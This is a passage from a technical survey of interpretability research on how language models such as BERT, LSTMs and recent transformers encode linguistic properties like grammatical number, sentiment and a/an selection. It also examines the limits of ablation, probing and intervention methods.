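|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 32 points | 13 | 1 point |
| 5 | 37 | 29 points | 17 | 0 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 points | 44 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 points |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 points |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most one point in any of the 12 layers. BERT therefore uses the grammatical number encoded at the noun in the early layers and at the verb position in the last layers. A probe can still read number from the noun in layer 11, but BERT no longer uses it there. A researcher who tested only the noun in layer 11 might wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use the subject's number at all.

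BERT also encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Removing the verbs' number directions from the noun didn't hurt performance, nor did removing the nouns' directions from the hidden verb. A probe trained on both kinds of word could predict number for either, but removing its directions from the hidden verb had little effect. A probe can therefore score well on mixed data by relying on a direction that BERT doesn't use at the verb.

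Much of the information about the noun reaches the verb indirectly, through other tokens. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb to the noun across several layers, and by up to 40 points when they stopped every token from attending to the noun.

These experiments removed grammatical number. Earlier, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement* (2021) introduced AlterRep, a method for reversing a property rather than removing it, and applied it to whether a word is inside a relative clause. BERT's choice of verb changed in the direction English grammar predicts, but by at most 35 percentage points.

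Hao and Linzen got a much larger effect by reversing grammatical number itself. They used sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and hid the verb, so that the model had to choose between "is" and "are". They computed two, four or eight number directions from the subjects' vectors and tried α values of 2, 3 and 5. The effect was largest with eight directions and α = 5. When they changed every token's vector in layer 8, the share of correct verbs fell from 91.7 to 15.4 per cent. Changing only the subject's vector lowered it to 57.5 per cent.

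Some sentences contain a second clue to the subject's number, which explains part of this difference. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is singular too. In sentences without such a clue, changing the subject's vector alone in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In sentences with one, changing the subject's vector had no effect, even when the clue's vector was changed too, so other tokens must also have carried the information. In layers 10 to 12, directions computed from subjects stopped working, but those computed from the hidden verb's position still worked and lowered accuracy to 7.6 per cent in layer 12. The main results were similar in 25 other BERT models with different random starting points.

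This is strong evidence that a small subspace encoding grammatical number can control BERT's choice of verb. Hao and Linzen conclude that linear encodings determine the choice entirely. That may be slightly too strong, because α = 5 reverses the vector's component in that subspace and makes it four times as large, enough to outweigh a weaker encoding of number elsewhere. Milder settings gave the same pattern but smaller effects. The subspace also has several dimensions rather than one.

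The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that interventions like these provide substantial evidence that language models represent syntactic features. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the interventions affect only the intended property.

### Damage to unrelated information

Lasri and colleagues based their removal experiments on Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing, which uses INLP to remove a property from BERT's vectors and then measures how well BERT predicts words. Two controls test whether losing the property caused the errors. The first removes the same number of random directions. The second attaches a code for the property's correct value to each altered vector and retrains the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers after this retraining, losing the property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the removal also removed other information.

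Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated part of this study and then replaced INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which remove far fewer directions. BERT's original word accuracy was 94.1 per cent. The figures in brackets come from removing the same number of random directions.

| Removal method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
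| INLP, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the repeated study, random removal did more damage than INLP for grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, so these INLP results provide no evidence that BERT uses either property. The more precise methods still support the conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, because random removal on the same scale did almost no damage. But the effects are much smaller. For grammatical relations, the loss falls from 87 points to between 7 and 15. Fine parts of speech now have the largest effect, whereas grammatical relations seemed the most important of the three in the original study.

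The newer methods also did better on the second control. With the correct grammatical relations added back, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 per cent after INLP.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues partly confirmed another finding by Elazar and colleagues, that removing information about broad parts of speech mostly affects function words. In the original study, with the words hidden, accuracy fell by 74 points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners, but by only 9 for nouns. The model replaced some function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" in one sentence. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found large losses for conjunctions and determiners with all three methods. But INLP lowered accuracy on particles by 44 points, while mean projection and LEACE had no effect on them, so INLP probably caused that loss by damaging other information.

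The original study also found no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how much BERT's predictions depend on it. That result is now less certain, because it relies on the size of the INLP effects and on only six properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiments on phrase boundaries because the data weren't available. INLP's imprecision matters less in those experiments, since removing too much information should have made an effect easier to find. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries before the final layer, which is consistent with the small effects they found on hidden words when they removed the information from the middle layers.

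A large effect from ablating a dimension is evidence of its use only if it clearly exceeds the effect of a comparable random change. Removing the same number of random dimensions may not be comparable. Suppose the dimension under study has a standard deviation of 10, while most others have a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to its average removes 100 times as much variance as doing the same to a typical dimension. A fairer control would remove random dimensions with the same total variance. This matters in the residual stream, where a few dimensions have extreme values.

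Another control is to check predictions that shouldn't depend on the property. Hao and Linzen applied their reversal to words other than nouns and verbs and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives the correct words lower probabilities. Changing these words along the number directions had no harmful effect, while changing them along eight random directions multiplied perplexity by 52.8 on average. The first result is good evidence that the number directions are specific to number. The second is harder to interpret, because the reversal changes a vector in proportion to how far it extends along each direction. If these words' vectors extend only slightly along the number directions, they may have changed much less than in the random test.

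### Values the model has never received

A replacement value may also be one that never occurs in normal use. The later layers' response to it then tells us little about what they normally do. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement as a dose on a continuous scale:

dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the two values in a minimal pair, and Δ is the gap between them. A dose of 0 is neutral, and doses of 1 and −1 match the two real values. If a dimension has values of 11 and 9, replacing the value with the average of 10 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of 10, which is ten times as far from the midpoint as either real value.

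Using the average avoids such extremes, but the average may not be a normal value. A dimension that is always close to +2 or −2 can average 0, a value it never takes. Resampling copies the value from another randomly chosen sentence, so each value is realistic by itself, but it can still create an unusual combination, such as a plural value in one dimension and singular values in all the others. Copying the whole vector from the other sentence of a minimal pair avoids this, but it no longer tests a single dimension.

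*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares removal and reversal directly, using BERT's choice of verbs. It measures *completeness*, whether separately trained probes read the intended value after the change, and *selectivity*, whether those probes' reading of another property stays the same. The other property is whether a nearby noun that isn't the subject, such as "keys" in "The boy with the keys", is singular or plural. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

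| Method | Type of change | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Three non-linear methods | Reversal | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 |

These are final-layer results. AlterRep used the same probe directions as INLP, so the difference between their results comes from reversing number rather than removing it. Canby and colleagues point out that replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence with the opposite number, but no English noun lacks number altogether. Their checking probes were trained on intact vectors, so they may make confident but meaningless predictions about vectors from which number has been removed. The low completeness scores therefore don't prove that INLP left the information in place. The later layers of BERT were also trained on intact vectors and may respond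 just as unpredictably, which is a good reason to prefer reversal where a property has a clear opposite.

In layers 1 to 9, the non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in those layers. But they changed only the masked verb's vector. Hao and Linzen succeeded with linear changes to the subject in the early layers, which suggests that any less linear encoding doesn't extend to every word in the sentence.

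### When later layers compensate

A component may also appear unnecessary because other parts of the model compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in a language model's factual recall. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, another attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might train it to compensate.

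Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, called self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. They removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, and tested the models on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the loss.

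One mechanism they identified is rescaling. LayerNorm divides a vector by the spread of its values, so removing a large component makes everything else bigger. Suppose a head supplies 2 of the 6 units of evidence for a word, and removing it reduces the vector's spread from 10 to 8. The other 4 units grow by a quarter to 5, so the total falls by 1 instead of 2. The same would happen after removing a dimension with extreme values, even if no other dimension held the same information.

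Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contribute to the repair through what they call anti-erasure. An effect like this can arise without any backup component taking over the ablated head's role. Suppose a head adds 3 units of evidence and a later neuron normally cancels 1 of them. Ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3.

Real backups also exist, and testing components one at a time can miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on a task where three heads copy the correct name into the output and eight others are known to back them up. Ranking the heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely distinguished the backups from the rest (AUC 0.60), but ranking them by how much more each head mattered once the three main heads were gone distinguished them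 clearly (AUC 0.94).

These studies concern heads and layers, so they don't show how often models repair the loss of a single dimension. Elazar and colleagues ran a somewhat closer test, removing information about broad parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, with no words hidden. When they removed it from one of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Later layers had apparently rebuilt much of the information, perhaps from other words or from traces that INLP can't remove. When they removed it from a layer in the second half of the network, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. If an ablation has little effect, it is therefore useful to probe the later layers again to check whether they rebuilt the information.

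A null result supports only the claim that the model doesn't need this dimension for these predictions, at this layer and these tokens, when the dimension is set to this replacement value. Hao and Linzen make a similar point about their own method, which can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but can't show that it doesn't.

Even without any repair, the effect of removing one dimension can be too small to notice. In the earlier example with nine dimensions and a majority vote, setting one dimension to zero lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, while setting five to zero lowers it from 98.0 to 89.6 per cent. Removing dimensions in groups can therefore reveal dependence that single removals miss. Larger groups also cause more general damage, so they need to be compared with random groups of the same size.

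## The strongest cases for a single dimension or direction

In the ablation studies on BERT, researchers had to change several directions, or dozens of dimensions, to control a word's form. Four other studies come closer to finding a property in a single dimension or direction. Two found individual units in recurrent networks, which most language models used before transformers such as BERT. Another found informative single dimensions in transformers after extra training on a two-way classification task, and the most recent found a direction in the input vectors of newer transformers.

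### A sentiment unit in a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a text one piece at a time and updates a running vector after each piece. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained such a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, usually a single character. Its vector had 4,096 dimensions, or units. They ran labelled reviews through the network, kept the final vector for each review, and trained a probe with an L1 penalty on these vectors to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

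One unit stood out among the probe's weights. Its values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A cut-off on this unit alone was 92.30 per cent accurate, compared with 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that a single number holds almost all the network's information about sentiment.

The unit is therefore very nearly sufficient for these reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether it is also the only unit that carries the information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, they deleted it and trained a new probe on the other 4,095 units.

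| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 92.3% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| Sentences from film reviews (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | 91.8% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 91.4% | 88.3% | 90.7% |

Deleting the unit lowered performance by less than one percentage point on every dataset, so it clearly isn't the only unit that carries the information. Using the unit alone lowered performance by about three points on the three datasets of shorter texts, so it is also less sufficient there.

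Donnelly and Roegiest also trained probes on 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most sets did better than the sentiment unit. They concluded that the unit doesn't contain all or most of the information about sentiment. But comparing 100 units with one isn't quite fair, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. When they tested every unit separately, a few came close to the sentiment unit and many were poor predictors. Both papers' conclusions therefore seem too strong. The unit has far more than an even share of the information, but the other units together have enough to replace it.

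To test whether the network uses the unit, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and negative at −1, though some of the negative ones also contained praise. This is good evidence that the unit can control the tone of the text. It is weaker evidence that the network normally depends on the unit, because the paper gives examples instead of counts and doesn't test whether the network could keep a consistent tone without the unit.

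The unit's value rises and falls as the network reads, following the sentiment of the current passage rather than the whole review. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford set, and the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent. Adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.2 per cent. When they averaged the vectors from the whole text instead of using the last one, the added words had almost no effect. The final vector therefore gives too much weight to the last few words, and the sentiment unit probably does too.

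The design of the network may explain why sentiment ended up on a coordinate. It is a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), which updates each unit c with two gates, numbers between 0 and 1:

new c = f × old c + i × candidate

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, and the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value enters. Every unit has its own gates, so rotating the axes would change what the network can do, unlike in a transformer's residual stream. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates may lead the network to align properties with its axes.

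Donnelly and Roegiest found a similar unit when they trained their own copy of the network, so the result wasn't specific to one training run. In later models, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found that one direction captures most of the information about sentiment, and confirmed through interventions that the models use it. Finding such a direction doesn't show that transformers have a single coordinate for sentiment.

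### Two units for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found much stronger evidence of use. They studied an LSTM with 1,300 units in two layers, which other researchers had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as "The boy near the cars", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "greets" than to "greet". They then set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the test.

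Two units had exceptional effects. In this table, a dash means a drop of less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
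| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Natural sentences from a corpus | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Both matter most when another noun with the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. Ablating any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy on these sentences to about chance.

The gates show how a unit can hold the number of "boy" while the network reads "near the cars". At "boy", the input gate of unit 988 opens and a negative value enters. The input gate then closes and the forget gate stays near 1, so the value changes little at "cars":

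new c ≈ 1 × old c + 0 × candidate = old c

A third unit, 1150, helps control these gates. Its value is positive from the subject to the verb, and its unusually strong connections to the two number units open their forget gates and close their input gates. The number units therefore depend on at least one other unit to control when they store a value.

Lakretz and colleagues also trained a probe on each number unit separately, using its value at the subject. The probes could still identify the subject's number at later words, so each unit seems sufficient in these sentences. They then trained a probe on all the other units at the subject. That probe worked for the next few words, but its AUC fell to almost zero at the second noun.

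An AUC of zero means that the probe got nearly every sentence the wrong way round, whereas missing information would give 0.5. This happened because the other units switched to the number of the latest noun, and in these test sentences the second noun always had the opposite number to the subject. Ten of these units seem to matter for easy sentences such as "The boy greets", because removing them did more damage there than removing random sets of ten.

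Units other than 776 and 988 therefore also carry grammatical number in general. These two may still be the only units that carry a subject's number when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. However, the researchers didn't train a new probe at the second noun, so other units could have held the subject's number in a different form. The ablation results suggest that any such copy had little influence on the verb.

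The study left out agreement across relative clauses, as in "The boy that the girls like greets the guy", because the verb inside the clause has its own subject. Removing the singular unit also made little difference to the natural sentences, so the unit's importance is clearest in sentences the researchers built to be difficult.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) extended the work to Italian with 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting points. In 19 of them, the most important unit stored the subject's number in the same way. Seven of these 19 networks used a single unit for both values. In one, for example, unit 815 was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. This is closer to "one dimension carries number" than the English result. Removing two units reduced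 average accuracy on number agreement to chance for sentences with a plural subject and a singular second noun. Similarly, removing three units reduced accuracy on gender agreement to near chance.

Removing more number units lowered accuracy for plural subjects to about 10 per cent. The networks predicted singular verbs by default, so setting the units to zero made them predict the singular in most sentences. A score far below chance can result from removal alone, so it doesn't show that a researcher has reversed the property.

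The follow-up also tested sentences in which one subject and its verb come between another subject and its verb, such as "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids...". The main number unit stores the number of "son" until "avoids", so the network has no reliable way to keep the number of "girl" until "loves". As Lakretz and colleagues predicted, the Italian network did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. When the inner subject and verb were adjacent, it did better than chance, probably because the short-range units could help. The main number unit therefore stores the number of only one subject at a time, so it does not carry the whole property of grammatical number.

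These number units are the best evidence so far that a language model can use a single coordinate for a grammatical property. But they were found in LSTMs. An LSTM's gates act on each coordinate separately, and it has to carry information forward in one running vector. A transformer can use attention to look back at the subject, so there is less reason to expect it to have a dedicated number unit.

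### High-variance dimensions after fine-tuning

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found single coordinates in transformers that could be used in place of the whole vector. They studied outlier dimensions, which they define as having at least five times the average variance. They first fine-tuned eight models, training each further on labelled examples of one task at a time. They used five two-way tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences have the same meaning.

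For each fine-tuned model, they took 500 training sentences, found the dimension with the highest variance and calculated its average value μ. They then applied a cut-off to each sentence's value x on that dimension:

label = 1 if x > μ + ε, otherwise 0

They tried 201 values of ε, from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, along with the reverse rule that assigns label 1 to low values. They kept the version that classified the training data best and tested it on other sentences.

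The next table gives average accuracy over the five tasks. Losses are relative to the full model's accuracy, so they aren't in percentage points. The last column uses the single dimension that did best instead of the one with the highest variance.

| Model | Full model | Highest-variance dimension | Relative loss | Relative loss with the best dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.85% | 2.48% |
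| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.12% | 1.90% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 7.48% | 5.20% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 11.44% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 12.58% | 10.27% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.33% | 1.50% |
| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 19.12% | 4.44% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.23% | 0.43% |

In GPT-2, the highest-variance dimension is close to sufficient on average. In BERT and RoBERTa it isn't, but some other dimension is. These scores are the highest among hundreds of dimensions, so chance probably inflates them a little.

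Relative losses can also make a dimension look better than it is. On the paraphrase task MRPC, always giving the more common answer is right 68.4 per cent of the time. GPT-2 reached 78.9 per cent with all its dimensions and 74.1 per cent with one, a relative loss of only 6 per cent. But its gain over always giving the more common answer fell from 10.5 points to 5.7, a loss of nearly half.

The larger problem is that fine-tuning could have created the result. A linear classifier for two labels uses only one direction, so training pushes the two classes apart along it, even if the original model had no direction for that property.

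This could also explain why single coordinates work so well. Suppose fine-tuning moves the classes to +10 and −10 along some direction, while every dimension has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A dimension with a weight of 0.3 in that direction has class averages of ±3 and a variance of 10, and a cut-off on it is 99.9 per cent accurate. A dimension with a weight of 0.05 has averages of ±0.5 and a variance of 1.25, and a cut-off on it is 69 per cent accurate. In this example, many dimensions share one strong signal, and those with the largest weights have both the highest variance and the highest accuracy.

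Rudman and colleagues found that a dimension's accuracy correlated strongly with its variance in most models and tasks, and that several dimensions often did well by themselves. On a task about whether a passage answers a question, using only BERT's highest-variance dimension lost 22.7 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while using only the dimension with the fifth-highest variance lost 0.56 per cent. Probably none of these dimensions is the only one that carries the information the task needs, although the study didn't delete any to check.

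Many of the outlier dimensions were the same across tasks. The three most extreme dimensions in GPT-2 before fine-tuning were still the most extreme afterwards, and Rudman and colleagues conclude that some models adapt the same small set of dimensions to each new task. If a dimension can indicate sentiment in one fine-tuned copy and paraphrase in another, its role after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what it encoded before. Applying the same cut-offs to the models before fine-tuning would be a better test of pretrained properties.

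They also suggest that the value of a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions. In their experiments, a cut-off on that dimension can often predict the correct label, but they didn't change its value and measure the effect. They cite earlier work in which removing outlier dimensions greatly lowered performance. This is some evidence that models use these dimensions, although the drop could be general damage from removing so much variance.

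### A direction for "a" and "an"

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, so they say "an hour" but "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for this distinction in the input embeddings of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Input embeddings are the tokens' vectors before the first layer.

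They took their labels from Wikipedia. A token counted as vowel-initial if at least 95 per cent of its appearances after an article followed "an", and as consonant-initial if at least 95 per cent followed "a". They dropped tokens that appeared after an article fewer than 30 times. This left about 9,000 to 10,000 tokens per model, roughly four-fifths of them consonant-initial.

A probe could do well on most of these words by identifying their first letter. To rule this out, Kim and Lee trained a logistic regression only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour", "honor", "one" and "university". A probe that relied on the first letter would get every exception wrong, and one that always answered "consonant" would get about 71 per cent of them right.

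| Model | Regular words | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 99.89% | 41 of 41 |
| Qwen | 99.85% | 39 of 41 |
| Gemma | 99.93% | 49 of 50 |

The scores for regular words come from five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the words and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating until every fifth has been tested. The direction is clearly sufficient, and the exceptions rule out spelling as the explanation. When Kim and Lee retrained the probe on resampled sets of words, the direction was almost the same each time, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.989, where 1 means identical. However, the direction is a weighted combination of all the dimensions, and the study doesn't show that any single coordinate would be enough.

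### Is the a/an direction the only one?

Kim and Lee next projected the direction out of every embedding and trained a new probe. Its accuracy fell sharply, and they concluded that the models encode the distinction in a one-dimensional subspace. Because one label is much more common than the other, they estimated chance accuracy by shuffling the labels 200 times and retraining the probe.

| Model | Regular words after removal | Chance level from shuffled labels | Exceptions after removal |
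|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 40.8% | 61.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen | 38.3% | 59.4% | 61.0% |
| Gemma | 51.7% | 56.9% | 42.0% |

The three scores in the first column are too low to be explained by the removal simply leaving no information. In that case they should be close to the chance level, but all three are below every one of the 200 shuffled results. Llama's is about 20 points below the average, a gap far too large to be bad luck.

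The likely cause is that Kim and Lee calculated the direction from all the regular words and then cross-validated on those same words. Suppose that, after the removal, vowel-initial and consonant-initial words both average 0 on some dimension. If the vowel-initial words in one fifth of the data happen to average +0.4, those in the other four fifths must average −0.1 to keep the overall average at 0. If the consonant-initial words in the same fifth average −0.4, the rest must average +0.1. A probe trained on the four fifths learns to classify low values as vowel-initial, the reverse of the pattern in the fifth it is tested on. The same happens in any other split where the class averages differ by chance.

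Logistic regression creates a balance of this kind. With the usual L2 penalty, the weights w of the trained probe satisfy

w = C × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is a word's embedding, yᵢ is 1 for vowel-initial words and 0 for the others, pᵢ is the probe's predicted probability that the word starts with a vowel, and the constant C sets the strength of the penalty. Projecting out w makes the sum on the right zero. The errors yᵢ − pᵢ also add up to zero, so the two classes now have exactly the same average embedding when each word is weighted by the size of the probe's error on it. Shuffling the labels destroys this balance, which would explain why the shuffled scores are higher.

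A similar problem occurs in brain-scan research. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* found below-chance accuracies when researchers removed a confound from the whole dataset before cross-validation. The effect disappeared when they removed it within each fold, using only the training data. Kim and Lee's direction could be refitted in the same way. Until someone does this, the cross-validated scores can't show how much information is left, because the bias could be hiding a weak signal.

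The exceptions don't have this problem, because Kim and Lee didn't use them to calculate the direction. After removing the direction, they also trained a small neural network on the regular words and tested it on the exceptions. They averaged its accuracy on the two classes, so chance was 50 per cent. It scored between 49 and 54 per cent, down from at least 98 per cent before the removal. This is better evidence that little usable information remains. But only about a dozen of Llama's 41 exceptions begin with a vowel sound, so the standard error is roughly nine points, and the test could easily miss a modest signal.

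Even if accuracy fell all the way to chance, that wouldn't show that the models have a special one-dimensional code, because removing one direction is always enough to hide a two-valued property from linear probes. The fall in accuracy on the exceptions is more informative, since the direction came from other words. But the probe was trained on regular words too, so it might have missed information that only a probe trained on exceptions could find.

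Using input embeddings also makes a single direction more likely. A token's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so the direction doesn't have to work across different contexts, as a direction for the tense of a sentence would. In these three models, the table of input embeddings also serves as the output layer, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its embedding and the model's final vector. After "an", the model has to raise the scores of well over a thousand vowel-initial tokens at once. If their embeddings share a direction, it can do this by moving its final vector along that direction.

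### Whether the models use the a/an direction

To test whether each model uses the a/an direction, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial tokens for it. They drew random embeddings with the same average and covariance as those of real words, removed the a/an direction and added back a chosen amount of it. They then put each token in a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate the sentence into English, starting with "I saw". Chinese has no equivalent of "a" and "an", so the sentence gave no other clue about which article to use.

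All three models strongly preferred "a" when the token's value on the direction was the average for consonant-initial words. They preferred "an", though less strongly, when it was the average for vowel-initial words. The versions of each token differed only along this direction, so the direction can control the choice of article. The researchers found similar effects in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, using a different model and direction for each language.

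Kim and Lee see this as evidence that the models apply a general rule instead of recalling the article for each word, because the artificial tokens were not in any model's training data. The experiment shows that the models have a general way of using the value, but not that they derived the value from the word's sound. A model could learn separately that "apple" follows "an" and "banana" follows "a", and store each fact as a value on the same direction. An artificial token with a high value would then get "an" too.

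In ordinary writing, a model chooses the article before it produces the noun. Kim and Lee therefore tested whether the model's vector just before the article already contains a forecast of the noun. For each layer, they trained a linear map from this vector to the final-layer vector one token later, from which the model predicts the noun. In the late layers, the map's top five words included the model's own next word after the article about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen positions.

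They then used the map in reverse to find the a/an direction in the earlier vector. They replaced the vector's value along this direction with the average for the other article in real text, rather than an extreme value. This reversed the model's choice of article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the best layer. The figure was 86 per cent in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

This is strong evidence that the direction affects the article, but the forecast may not be the reason. Just before the article, the late layers already contain the model's choice between "a" and "an". Since "an" nearly always comes before a vowel sound, the map could have learned to predict a noun starting with a vowel from the choice of "an". Reversing the map would then give the direction for the article itself, and changing that direction would change the article even if the forecast played no part. In the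 70-billion-parameter model, the intervention worked only in the final layers, later than the forecast appeared, which fits this explanation.

The direction may also have less to do with sound than its name suggests. When Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an artificial noun began with a vowel or consonant sound, moving the token along the direction had a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. They labeled words by whether "a" or "an" came before them in Wikipedia, not by pronunciation, so it might be more accurate to call it a direction for words that follow "an".

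## Why many properties need more than one dimension

The choice between "a" and "an" has only two values, and nearly every word always takes the same one. Many linguistic properties are more complicated because they have three or more values, have values that don't fit on a line, or have a label that covers several different things. Such a property can need several directions, even before superposition and the choice of axes spread each direction over many dimensions.

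### Properties with three or more values

The average vectors for two values of a label always lie on a line, those for three lie in a plane, and those for K lie in a space of at most K − 1 dimensions. A label with K values can therefore need up to K − 1 directions, which is two for past, present and future, and 31 for a case label with 32 values.

Suppose the three tenses are equally common and their average vectors form an equilateral triangle with sides of four units. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe that uses both dimensions of the triangle's plane classifies about 96 per cent of sentences correctly. On the best single axis, the averages fall at −2, 0 and 2. With cut-offs at −1 and 1, a probe on that axis correctly classifies 84 per cent of the sentences in the outer two tenses but only 68 per cent of those in the middle one, or 79 per cent overall.

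If the averages were instead at −4, 0 and 4 along one axis, that axis alone would be 97 per cent accurate, so K − 1 is only an upper limit. Tense has a natural order that could produce this arrangement. Grammatical gender and case don't, which may be why Stańczak and colleagues found that BERT spreads gender over more dimensions in languages with three genders than in languages with two.

A model can also have separate units for separate values. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 10,000 addition problems and looked for MLP neurons that indicated the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron by its estimated contribution to the model's answer. Each of the ten digits had a different best neuron, with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.999. The neuron for 7 distinguishes sums ending in 7 from all others, but it gives little information about which of the other nine digits a sum ends in. As a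 check, they also searched for neurons that track the remainder after dividing by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, every AUC was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the search doesn't find a good neuron for every label.

### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need several dimensions even though they can't be split into simpler ones. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the axes separates it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Among the best candidates in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B were the days of the week, which formed a circle in calendar order. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the position of day *d* is

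(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. This axis alone can't distinguish the days in each pair. Rotating the axis can separate all seven days, but even on the best axis the two closest days are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbouring days on the circle.

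On a circle, moving one day later is always the same rotation. If a model instead spaced the days evenly along a line from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be the farthest apart, and moving one day later would be a small step forward from six of the days and a large step back from Sunday.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They then moved the starting day's vector to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. The two dimensions of the circle are therefore nearly enough for these models to do the task. Because the intervention also removed any copies of the day elsewhere in the vector, it doesn't show that the circle is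 the only place the models encode the day.

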